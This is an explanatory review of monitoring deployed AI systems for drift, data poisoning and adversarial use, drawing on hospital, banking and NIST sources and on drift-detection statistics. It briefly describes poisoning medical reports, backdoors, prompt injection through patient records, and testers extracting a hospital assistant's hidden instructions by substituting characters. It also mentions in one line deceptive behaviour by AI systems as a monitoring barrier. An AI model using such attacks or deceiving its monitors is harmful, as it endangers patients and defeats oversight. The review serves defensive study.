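# Monitoring deployed AI systems for drift, data poisoning and adversarial use in high-trust settings

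## What is monitored after deployment, and by whom

Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and analysing data about an AI system while people use it for real work. Hospitals, banks, law firms, public agencies and operators of critical infrastructure have reason to do it, whether the system is a sepsis alarm, a fraud score or a language model, because tests before release cover only the cases the testers thought of, and the data, the users and sometimes the model itself change afterwards. These organisations monitor mainly for drift, data poisoning and adversarial use. Drift is a change after deployment in the data a model receives, in the relation between inputs and correct answers, or in the model's behaviour. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of data that a model learns from or consults. Adversarial use means using a deployed model to attack it, copy it or harm others.

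### A hospital assistant that reads patient notes

Duke University Health System in North Carolina runs a language-model assistant called Scout. A clinician opens a patient's chart and types a task such as "summarize this admission". Scout searches the notes, laboratory results and medication data and writes an answer that cites the source of each claim. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 80,465 tasks by 2,635 users over eleven months, on the records of 37,002 patients. The paper describes defects and security tests but no real attack, so some of what follows is hypothetical.

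Drift could begin when a laboratory changes its units or a new specialty brings its own abbreviations. The notes would then differ from those on which clinicians had tested Scout, and answers could get worse without any error message. A new version of the underlying model could have the same effect. In April 2026 Duke's clinicians found that the model occasionally misread doses written out in prose and added them up wrongly. Yeh and colleagues do not attribute this to any change in the notes or the model, so it is an ordinary defect rather than drift, but a doctor reading one bad summary could not have told which it was.

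Poisoned data might show no obvious signs of tampering. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes using a language model to rewrite medical reports so that the severity of a finding changes slightly while the style and internal consistency are preserved. If such a report reached a Duke chart, Scout could quote and cite it accurately. Citations guard against invented facts but do little against a false source. An attacker might also corrupt the model's training data, which the hospital never sees, perhaps to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

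Adversarial use can come through what a user types or through the patient's chart. Its best-known form is prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text as instructions. *MPIB* (2026), a benchmark of 9,697 medical test cases, separates direct injection from injection through documents that the system retrieves. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) considers an attacker who writes into the patient record and a defender who does not know which part of it, if any, is hostile. It does not address how the text gets there, but a referral letter or a record from another hospital would be plausible routes.

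Duke's security office tried some of this before the wide release. Its testers failed to pull data from one patient's record into another's. Microsoft Defender for AI, a commercial detector, raised alerts on their jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its rules. By substituting characters, the testers extracted more of Scout's hidden instructions than Duke intended, and the team fixed that before the rollout.

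### The parties and their records

The developer trains and supplies a model, and the operator uses it in its own work. A cloud host may run the developer's model on its own infrastructure for operators. The end user types the request or acts on the answer. At Duke, the hospital system is the operator and also built the software around the model, and the clinicians are the end users. Yeh and colleagues estimated costs from Azure OpenAI prices, which suggests that OpenAI is the developer and Microsoft is the cloud host. Patients have none of these roles, although most of the data concern them.

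*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that a Brussels university hospital runs on its own premises with the model Qwen3-235B. Because the hospital hosts the model itself, it can record things that Duke probably cannot.

What there is to record varies with the system, but seven kinds of signal recur.

| Signal | In a note-reading assistant | Weakness as evidence |
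|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The clinician's task and the notes retrieved for it | A changed input need not produce a worse answer |
| Outputs | The summary and its citations | A wrong answer can read well |
| Confidence scores | The probability that the model gives to an answer or to each word | Models can be confident and wrong |
| Internal activations | The numbers that the model computes while it reads and writes | Only a party that runs the model can capture them |
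| Tool calls | Each search of the chart, in order, with its result | They show the steps and leave the reason for them to inference |
| Account metadata | User, role, time, volume and cost | They show who and how much, seldom why |
| Later labels | A pharmacist's correction, or the diagnosis at discharge | They come late, for some cases only, or never |

A label is the correct answer for a case, learned later or supplied by a person. Activations are the values a model computes internally as it processes an input. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) extracts them from medical language models during prompt injection attacks and turns them into words a monitor can read. A hospital that uses its model only through a cloud service would normally need the host or the developer to do this.

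*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, uses a more detailed list of eleven signals. It also stresses the difference between the property being monitored and the proxy used to measure it. For example, a team can detect a shift in a model's outputs without labels, but that shift alone does not establish that the model has become less accurate.

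Logs also contain errors. Scout's are unusually well organized, since each task is linked to one user, one patient record, one response and one set of citations. Even so, Yeh and colleagues found 1,403 duplicates among 82,171 source records, and another 869 records whose data had probably shifted out of the expected columns. Token counts, the usual measure of how much text a model has processed, were missing for about 6% of the tasks they kept. A second export of user sessions contained 101 fewer users than the first. A monitor that compares one month with the next would detect faults like these as readily as a change in the model. When a defect emerged, Duke could still use the logs to identify the users it might have affected.

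### Why high-trust settings are harder

A high-trust setting is a use in which errors cause serious harm and the data are confidential by law, contract or classification. The harm from errors is easiest to see in medicine. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a physicians' review of 1,469 encounters from mid-2024 at 16 Kenyan clinics, where a language model built into the medical record advised clinicians. The reviewers judged the advice actively harmful in 115 encounters, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final documentation. In 118 encounters, the tool fully removed a risk present in the clinician's first notes. The 7.8% rate of harmful advice should not be applied to current models. The more lasting finding is that more than half of the harmful advice reached the final documentation even though it had to pass through a clinician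 each time.

Confidentiality limits the remedy, because the records that would best reveal a fault are the patient's notes, the client's file or the classified cable. Some operators also contract for zero data retention, under which the developer, with stated exceptions, does not store prompts and responses after processing a request. Reviewers who do have access may also lack the expertise to recognize a fault. The wrong dose totals at Duke were plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical documentation could spot them, so an engineer with full access to the logs might have missed them.

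Serious attacks are probably rare in any one organisation, so even a detector with a low false-positive rate can raise more false alarms than true ones.

### Baselines, thresholds and the base rate

Most monitoring compares live behaviour with a baseline, which is recorded past behaviour or data used as the standard. The monitor raises an alarm when live behaviour departs from the baseline by a set amount, called the threshold. Naveed and colleagues point out that the same measurement can lead to different conclusions depending on the choice of baseline and threshold.

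Scout's costs show how much the choice of baseline matters. The median cost of a task fell 80%, from $1.35 in February 2026 to $0.27 in the first week of August. A monitor with a February baseline and a threshold of, for example, 30% would have raised an alert. One harmless cause was that between May and July Duke had phased out the option to search a patient's entire history in favor of a two-year window, which gave the model less text to process. Measured against a baseline taken after that change, the fall would have been much smaller. But updating the baseline too readily makes a slow decline look normal.

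A detector of hostile requests has a detection rate, the share of hostile requests it flags, and a false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a request raises both. The person reading the alarms wants to know what share of alarms are real, which depends on both rates and on the base rate, the share of all requests that are hostile.

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 10 are hostile. If its detector catches 95% of the hostile requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it will flag about 1,000 harmless requests a day and, on average, 9.5 hostile ones.

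- True alarms: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 a day
- False alarms: 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000 a day
- Share of alarms that are real: 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 1,000) ≈ 0.94%

In general, with detection rate *d*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *p*, the share of alarms that are real is *dp* ÷ (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is tiny, most alarms come from harmless requests. Even a perfect detection rate would give only 10 real alarms among 1,010, which is still under 1%. Lowering the false-positive rate helps much more, but for half the alarms to be real, it would have to fall roughly a hundredfold, to about one harmless request in 105,000. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alarm, a thousand alarms a day take 83 hours to review, and the reviewers must also be cleared to read the material.

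On Scout's 80,465 tasks, the same detector would produce about 80 false alarms in eleven months, which one person could read. At the same base rate, the hospital should expect fewer than one hostile request in that time, and a missed attack would not show up in the statistics, so the hospital would learn almost nothing about whether the detector works. A developer or cloud host that sees the traffic of many operators has more attacks to learn from, but it also gets the thousand false alarms a day.

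### The state of the field according to NIST

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) surveys monitoring practice, drawing on 87 papers and three online workshops held in April and May 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. One workshop had 33 federal staff, another had 26 outside experts, and the third had 157 participants from a NIST consortium. These figures add up to 216, but the document elsewhere gives a total of more than 250. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes.

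Out of this material came six categories of monitoring:

- functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended
- operational: whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure
- human factors: whether the system is transparent to people and of high quality
- security: whether it withstands attacks and misuse
- compliance: whether it keeps to laws, standards and directives
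- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes human flourishing

Drift belongs mainly under functionality, and poisoning and adversarial use under security. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. If a hospital chart were poisoned, for example, the first visible sign might be a drop in the quality of answers, which the hospital would treat as a functionality problem and give to the wrong team. The survey's list of difficulties also covers security only thinly. The only barrier listed specifically under security is detecting deceptive behaviour by the AI system itself, and data poisoning has no entry of its own.

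The general finding is that best practices, validated methods and even common terms are still "nascent". Participants complained that they lacked agreed baselines, the "deviation thresholds" that should trigger a review, and reliable correct answers to check outputs against. Some did not know what the plan was once a monitor had found an anomaly, and one asked how to monitor at all on an air-gapped network, which has no outside connection. Who should do the monitoring was also an open question.

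These findings are evidence of what practitioners find difficult. Rao and colleagues did not test any methods, so an operator cannot use their survey to judge whether a given drift detector works or how often anyone poisons a hospital's records. The participants were people interested enough to attend, and the literature search stopped in June 2025.

The review by Naveed and colleagues comes closer to showing whether the methods work, and its findings are not encouraging. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine evaluate monitoring in live production. Some of this is to be expected, because 39 of the 94 sources in the whole review are websites for tools, where few readers would expect a controlled trial. But the review excluded methods with no sign of practical use, so these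 are the tools that organisations can buy or install. For generative AI, which includes Scout, the evidence comes mostly from outside the academic literature and relies on vendors' own claims.

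## Detecting drift in inputs and outputs

A drift monitor compares recent cases with a baseline, and the right comparison depends on what has changed. The input, *x*, might be a patient's age and laboratory results, and the correct answer, *y*, might be whether the patient develops sepsis. *P(x)* describes how often each kind of input occurs, *P(y)* describes how often each answer is correct, and *P(y | x)* describes how likely each answer is to be correct for a given input.

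### Three kinds of drift

Covariate shift is a change in *P(x)* while *P(y | x)* stays the same. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical sepsis model whose patients become younger. This shift needs no alarm, because the model saw plenty of young adults in training and their risk is easier to predict. A shift to patients much older than those in the training data would also be covariate shift, but it could do real harm.

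Label shift is a change in *P(y)*, how common each label is, while *P(x | y)*, what cases with each label look like, stays the same. A bank would see it if criminals doubled the share of fraudulent card payments from 0.1% to 0.2% without changing their methods. A payment with a given fraud score would then be more likely to be fraudulent. *P(y | x)* therefore changes too, so the textbook categories overlap. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, doubt that real changes follow such patterns. For example, a flu season makes a disease more common, while mutations and partly effective vaccines also change its symptoms.

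Concept shift is a change in *P(y | x)*. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained before there was a vaccine to predict deaths from COVID-19. After mass vaccination, it would dangerously overestimate the risk, because patients with the same inputs had become less likely to die.

Monitoring inputs and outputs cannot detect pure concept shift, in which *P(x)* stays constant. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 children a month, of whom 20 develop sepsis. A new bacterial strain raises that to 60, but the children's ages and vital signs on admission look the same as before. Charts of the inputs stay flat, and so do charts of the outputs, because an unchanged model gives the same inputs the same scores. The 40 extra cases appear only in the later diagnoses. A real strain would probably alter some laboratory value as well, but monitoring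 cannot rely on that.

Label shift is easier to detect from unlabeled data. The input distribution is *P(x)* = Σ *P(x | y)P(y)*, so if septic and healthy patients have different inputs, a rise in the proportion of septic patients will change that distribution.

### Four ways to compare old data with new

Credit-risk teams often use the population stability index. An analyst divides the baseline values of one feature into bins, counts recent cases in the same bins, and computes

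PSI = Σ (*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*) × ln(*aᵢ* ÷ *bᵢ*)

where *bᵢ* is the baseline share in bin *i* and *aᵢ* is the recent share. For example, applicants' incomes might move from 50%, 30% and 20% in three bins to 40%, 30% and 30%.

| Income | Baseline | Recent | Difference | ln(recent ÷ baseline) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
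| High | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |

The products add up to about 0.063. Many teams treat a value below 0.1 as stable and a value above 0.25 as a major change, so they would call this one stable. Those cut-offs are conventions that correspond to no fixed error rate and ignore the number of cases. With ten bins, a large baseline and only 100 recent cases, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.09 and exceeds 0.1 roughly a third of the time. With 100,000 recent cases, chance produces about 0.0001, so an index of 0.063 would be overwhelming evidence of a change, but it would not show that the change is harmful.

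The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares old and new cases without sorting them into bins. For every value *z*, it compares the share of old cases at or below *z* with the share of new ones, and its statistic is the largest gap between them. At the edges of the income bins, the cumulative shares are 50%, 80% and 100% before and 40%, 70% and 100% after, so the largest gap at those edges is 0.10. The analyst looks up the p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if nothing had changed. At the 5% level, the gap must be at least about 0.06 for two samples of 1,000 to count as different, and about 0.19 for two samples of 100.

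Both methods examine one feature at a time, so they can miss a change in how features combine. Maximum mean discrepancy compares whole cases. It relies on a kernel, a formula that scores the similarity of two cases between 0 and 1, and it computes

MMD² = average similarity among old cases + average similarity among new cases − 2 × average similarity between old and new cases

If nothing has changed, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. To get a p-value, the analyst shuffles the "old" and "new" tags many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a result at least as large as the real one. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of cases, so the test requires a lot of computation on large samples.

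The fourth method is to train a classifier to tell old data from new, using half of each set for training and the other half for testing. If the two sets have the same distribution, the classifier should do no better than chance. Suppose it correctly classifies 550 of 1,000 test cases, half of them old and half new. Chance alone would produce a score that high less than once in a thousand attempts, so the data have almost certainly changed. The classifier also ranks the new cases by how much they differ from the old ones, so a reviewer can start with the most different.

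### Text and images

A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, and a clinical note has no natural columns. Analysts therefore convert such data into a shorter list of numbers before running the same tests. This list can be an embedding, in which a neural network gives similar items similar numbers, or the deployed model's own output, such as the probability it gives to each class.

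Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) made the best-known early comparison of these choices in *Failing Loudly*. They took two standard image datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs, and simulated ten kinds of shift, including added noise, rotation and the removal of images from one class. The table gives the share of shifts that each method detected at the 5% level.

| What the test compared | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
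|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities, one Kolmogorov-Smirnov test each | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, one Kolmogorov-Smirnov test each | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Embeddings from an untrained network, maximum mean discrepancy | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Old and new images, by a trained classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The model's own class probabilities did best overall, and operators often have them already. The size of the shift mattered more than the choice of method. The best method detected 54% of large shifts with 20 images, but needed 10,000 to detect the same share of small ones. A ward that sees 20 patients a week would therefore detect a small shift very late or not at all.

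These results are old and come from small image classifiers. Rabanser and colleagues left language to future work. A generative assistant such as Duke's Scout has no fixed list of classes, so its operator would have to compare embeddings of the answers, or simpler measures such as their length and the share that cite a source. The embedding model must stay fixed, because a new version would shift all the embeddings at once and look like drift. Naveed and colleagues say that a system that retrieves documents needs separate checks on retrieval and on the written answer, because otherwise nobody can tell which one caused a bad result.

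Reducing the data to fewer dimensions discards information. Two different inputs can produce the same embedding or class probabilities, so a shift between them would go unnoticed. Rabanser and colleagues thought this unlikely to happen by accident, but did not offer their method as a defence against an attacker.

### Why daily testing produces false alarms

The 5% level applies to a single test. A bank that tests 100 features every day should expect 100 × 0.05 = 5 false alarms a day when nothing has changed, or about 1,800 a year. The Bonferroni correction, which Rabanser and colleagues used within each comparison, divides the level by the number of tests. This lowers it to 0.05% per feature, so the chance of any false alarm on a given day is at most 5%. Because the bank repeats the tests every day, it should still expect about 18 false alarms a year.

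Using simulated data, Podkopaev and Ramdas computed an ordinary confidence bound with a 10% error rate and recalculated it as observations arrived, up to 1,000 of them. At any single moment the bound was wrong about as often as expected, but the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once quickly passed 10%.

An operator could instead divide a fixed error budget among all future tests, giving each test a smaller share than the one before. One standard schedule gives the *i*-th test a share of 6 ÷ (π²*i*²). With daily testing and a total budget of 5%, the test on day 30 would have a significance level of about 0.003% and would detect only a very large change.

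### Tests designed for continuous use

Sequential tests keep their false alarm rate below a chosen limit, however often someone checks the results. The version by Podkopaev and Ramdas tests directly for harmful drift, meaning a rise in the model's error rate beyond what the operator is willing to accept. It needs labels, which may arrive late.

1. From labelled baseline cases, compute an upper confidence bound on the old error rate.
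2. After each newly labelled case, compute a lower bound on the new error rate. This bound comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct together with a chosen probability.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

In one of their simulations, the tolerance was 5 percentage points, and 1,000 baseline cases put the upper bound about 2.5 points above the observed error rate. If that observed rate were 10%, the alarm would sound once the lower bound passed about 17.5%. The operator sets the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm in advance, and the guarantee holds even if the data drift gradually.

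For gradual drift, the test tracks the average error since monitoring began, so a long period of low error can hide a sudden increase. After 10,000 cases at 10% error, a jump to 30% would take 6,000 more cases to bring the average up to 17.5%. Starting a new test at every time step, and raising an alarm when any of them does, fixes this. It also replaces the guarantee on the probability of ever raising a false alarm with one on the average time between false alarms. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies another change detector to the same problem, with a detection delay that shortens as the harm grows. The approach is still used as a benchmark, for instance in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026).

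Conformal test martingales detect drift by betting. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) score each new case by how unusual it is, for example by the gap between the prediction and the correct answer. They rank that score among the earlier ones to get a p-value between 0 and 1. If the order of the cases carries no information, which is roughly what "no drift" means, the p-values spread evenly over that range.

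An imaginary gambler then starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the p-values will not be spread evenly. If the gambler bets on small values, each new p-value *p* multiplies the capital by 1 − (*p* − 0.5). A *p* of 0.05 multiplies it by 1.45 and a *p* of 0.90 by 0.60. Without drift, the average factor is exactly 1, and the probability of ever reaching a capital of *c* is at most 1 ÷ *c*. An alarm set at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off if there is no drift. Thirteen p-values of 0.05 in a row would trigger it. Vovk and colleagues divide the capital between bets on small values, bets on large values and no bet, because nobody knows in advance which way the data will move.

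In one test, models trained to rate white wines were switched to red ones. Over 1,000 simulations with the alarm threshold set at 100, the median delay before the alarm was 55 red wines for a neural network and 720 for another type of model with a different score. The fastest method, with a median of 29, measured how far each wine's chemistry was from the training data. It ignored the ratings, so it could not have detected whether they were getting worse.

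One weakness of the method is that the gambler's capital shrinks during long quiet periods and takes time to recover. Vovk and colleagues address this by comparing the current capital with its earlier values, but this weakens the guarantee. Podkopaev and Ramdas found two more problems in simulations. If the shift is present from the first day, the cases all resemble one another and the capital never grows. A slow harmless drift also produced much the same curves as a slow harmful one.

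Prinster and colleagues address the second problem by giving more weight to the baseline cases that resemble current inputs, so that an ordinary change in the mix of patients raises no alarm. A second martingale monitors only the inputs. If both martingales raise an alarm, the inputs have shifted too far for reweighting to work. If only the main one does, concept shift is the more likely cause. When they simulated concept shift in three public datasets, on medical spending, bicycle hire and superconductors, their method detected it after an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases, respectively. The sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas needed 537, 603 and 803 at the same 1% false-alarm probability. The advantage was smaller against the version of that test that restarts continually, and it disappeared on the bicycle data.

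These are good results, but the main martingale still needs labels, and the researchers leave trials in real hospitals to later work. They also had to add a missing assumption to their theory after publication, although they report that the experimental findings stand. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes a software package with three ready-made martingales and recommends them for judging a whole stream of data rather than single odd cases.

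### Seven hospitals in Toronto

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed recent clinical evidence. The study used the records of 143,049 patients on general medicine wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020 to build a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. The detector applied maximum mean discrepancy to the model's outputs and needed no labels. To test continuous monitoring, it compared a rolling 14-day window with the baseline, moving forward one day at a time. The monitoring was simulated on old records, so no clinician received an alarm.

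The detector found shifts between age groups, between admission sources and between types of hospital. It found a shift when a model from community hospitals was used at academic ones, but not the reverse. At one hospital, it also found a shift when doctors ordered fewer D-dimer and BNP blood tests. It found none between the sexes or after two hospitals upgraded their troponin test. It found no shift in data from the COVID-19 pandemic as a whole, but with the 14-day window it found one in April 2020, during the first wave. The length of the window can therefore determine whether a monitor detects a shift.

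Subasri and colleagues then used the recorded deaths to check for harm to the model's performance, measured by the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect ranking of patients by risk. AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease after the changes in blood tests, and by 0.26 for those with diseases of the nervous system after the BNP change. They also report that retraining after each detected shift raised AUC by 0.44 compared with an unchanged model. This number is hard to believe because it would mean the unchanged model was close to guessing.

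### Does detected drift matter?

A common objection to drift detection is that most of the drift it finds does no harm, so staff learn to ignore the alarms. Rabanser and colleagues split a collection of photographed objects so that the old images showed one side of the objects and the new images showed the other. Their tests detected the shift, but the classifier was as accurate as before. They also found a harmless shift between the official training and test sets of a dataset of handwritten digits, where the sixes lean slightly differently, with a p-value of about 3 in 10 billion. When Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted digits in several ways, only moving them sideways or up and down consistently hurt accuracy, although to a person this looks like the mildest change.

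None of this shows that *most* detected drift is harmless in a working hospital or bank. The shifts in Toronto did reduce performance, although the researchers had picked scenarios that seemed likely to do so. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* reports second-hand that a widely used sepsis alert was deactivated during the pandemic because it could not adapt to changing patient demographics. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, cites practitioners who report that some shifts are harmless and that some failures produce no detectable shift. The claim that some shifts are harmless is too weak to support the objection, and failures without a detectable shift are a reason not to rely on input tests alone.

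The usual response is to test directly for harmful change, as Podkopaev and Ramdas do. This is the better basis for an alarm that leads someone to withdraw or retrain a model, but it requires labels, and an average can hide harm to a small group. In Toronto, the loss was much larger for patients with nervous-system diseases than for those with respiratory disease. Testing each group separately would help, but it would need more labels and bring back the multiple-testing problem.

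Input tests are still useful for deciding which cases to label first. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an expert label the cases that the old-versus-new classifier ranks as most unusual, and check the model's answers on those. In their experiments, labeling 0.1% to 1% of the new cases was enough for a good estimate of accuracy. For 10,000 new patients, that would mean 10 to 100 chart reviews. Because these are the most unusual cases, the result could exaggerate the overall loss of accuracy.

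Even a correct drift alarm does not identify the cause. Leest and colleagues describe a retailer whose model predicts which customers will leave. Visits from younger users suddenly drop, triggering a drift alarm. The company may have run a campaign aimed at older shoppers, in which case it should wait. A competitor's sale may have changed younger customers' behaviour, in which case the model needs retraining. Or someone may have changed a data format without telling anyone, in which case the pipeline needs repair. The drift statistic would be the same in all three cases. The company could distinguish them by checking the campaign calendar, the error logs and the age of the stored data.

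Leest and colleagues call this information context and argue that monitoring research has neglected it. Many companies use it informally. Their engineers write rules, such as an alert when the share of premium accounts changes by more than ten percent, and record the reasons in chat messages or private notes. Naveed and colleagues found that most monitoring concentrates on the step where the model produces its output, and that none of their sources covered a whole production system. Some context also belongs in the baseline. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* lists seasons and changes in clinical protocol among the causes of shift in hospital data, so a ward's January data may be better compared with the previous January than with July. A dated log of changes in laboratory practice takes little effort to keep, and in Toronto it would have given anyone investigating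 the D-dimer alarm an obvious place to start.

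## Estimating lost accuracy when correct answers arrive late

The tests that detect a harmful loss of accuracy all need labels. In high-trust work, labels often come late, exist only for some cases, or change because people acted on the model's prediction.

### Why labels are late or missing

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that a bank may learn that a card payment was fraudulent only after an investigation, a customer's report or a chargeback, and that a borrower may default months after the lending decision. If a bank starts using a new credit model in January 2026 and grants three-year loans, it will not have complete labels for that month's customers until 2029.

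An earlier outcome can sometimes stand in for the final one. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests that a hospital that uses a model to predict 30-day survival also track how well the model predicts 5-day survival, as a "canary". Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, call such stand-ins surrogate labels and give billing codes and laboratory results as further examples. They warn that surrogates are noisy and can become less reliable over time. For instance, a new treatment that postponed deaths from day 4 to day 20 would improve 5-day survival without changing 30-day survival.

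Some labels never arrive. Suppose a bank refuses 300 of 1,000 loan applicants because its model rates them as risky. The bank's records would look the same whether 200 of those 300 would have repaid or all of them would have defaulted. Blocked card payments raise the same problem, and retraining on approved loans alone can preserve the model's mistake. The bank could approve a random tenth of the applicants it would normally refuse and count each of those 30 loans as ten. This gives an unbiased but rough estimate, and the bank loses money on the loans that default.

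Software can at least collect the labels that exist. *DEPLOYR* (2023) describes a framework that extracts outcomes from the medical record and pairs them with a model's earlier predictions. Each model has its own extraction program, which will also copy any bias in the record into the labels.

### When a successful alarm looks like a failure

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in the next six hours. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure holds, and the record shows a high-risk prediction with no event.

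The effect can be large. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, the alarm flags 100. Without the extra treatment, 50 of the flagged patients and 10 of the others would have gone into shock. The treatment prevents shock in 30 of those 50.

| | If nobody had acted on the alarm | As recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Shock among 100 flagged patients | 50 | 20 |
| Shock among 900 other patients | 10 | 10 |
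| Share of alarms that are real | 50% | 20% |
| Sensitivity (share of shock cases flagged) | 83% | 67% |

More effective treatment can make a model look worse even when the model has not changed. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this with a published hospital model. As treatment after an alarm became more frequent and more effective, the recorded AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A hospital that relied on the recorded AUC might switch off a model that was saving patients.

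Their correction estimates how many events the model has prevented. Let *D* be the bad outcome, *A* an alarm, and *C* the model's effect on the outcome rate, which is the recorded rate minus the rate there would have been without the model. Then:

- True share of real alarms = *P(D | A)* − *C* ÷ *P(A)*
- True sensitivity = 1 − *P(D | no A)* × *P(no A)* ÷ (*P(D)* − *C*)

In the example, the recorded rate is 3% and the rate without the model would have been 6%, so *C* is −0.03. The share of real alarms becomes 0.20 + 0.03 ÷ 0.10 = 50%, and sensitivity becomes 1 − 0.01 ÷ 0.06 = 83%, which matches the first column.

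A real hospital does not know the 6%, so it has to work out *C* from the treatment:

*C* = (effect per treated patient now × share treated now) − (effect per treated patient before × share treated before)

If nobody received the treatment before, a tenth of patients receive it now, and it lowers their risk by 30 percentage points, *C* is −0.30 × 0.10 = −0.03. The treatment effect is hard to estimate because doctors treat the sickest patients first, which makes a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients misleading. The hospital must adjust for everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and no test can confirm that it has done so. When every alarm leads to one additional treatment, an error of 10 percentage points in the treatment effect produces an error of the same size in the estimated share of alarms that are real. The error is smaller if alarms mostly change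 which patients get treated rather than how many, as when intensive care is already full.

The method also assumes that the model influences doctors only through its alarms. It handles only a yes-or-no outcome with one prediction per patient, whereas many hospital alarms recalculate their scores throughout a stay. In simulations with a million patients, the corrected figures closely followed the true ones, but Ansari and colleagues have not yet shown that they do so in a working hospital.

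To get around this problem, a hospital could also withhold the model's output for randomly chosen patients. This gives labels unaffected by the model's output, but it becomes hard to defend once the alarm is part of normal care. The hospital could monitor patients' outcomes instead of the model, but deaths can rise or fall for many reasons. Adding "received treatment" to the model as an input can make the problem worse, since treated patients tend to be sicker and the model may learn that treatment raises risk.

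Under the same assumptions, the rate of bad outcomes among patients without an alarm needs no correction. A rise in this rate deserves attention, although it could be due to sicker patients as well as a worse model. The rate would also be distorted if doctors were reassured by the absence of an alarm and treated these patients less.

Official advice does not always account for predictions that change outcomes. Helsedirektoratet, the Norwegian Directorate of Health, recommends recording discrepancies between a model's predictions and actual clinical outcomes. This is sensible for a model that reads X-rays, but for a sepsis alarm, a simple count of discrepancies would include every patient whom the alarm helped to save, because the predicted outcome did not occur.

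### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic medical records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. A 2021 external validation by Wong, Otles and colleagues found an AUC of 0.63 and a sensitivity of 33%, and only 12% of alarms were real, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* later pooled three studies with 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 0.65. Results varied widely between sites, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

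Drift may have contributed, but design faults are a simpler explanation. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so it was partly predicting what the doctor already suspected. Its developers had also compared its predictions with labels that were not based on clinical criteria.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Epic said that by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, starting immediately after each one switched over. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients.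 With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged encounters were real cases. When each score was judged by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours, staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case.

The threshold that achieved 60% sensitivity was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or get too many alarms. The study also excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a completed blood count, because the model gives no reliable score for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the reported sensitivity overstates the share of all sepsis cases that the alarm would catch there.

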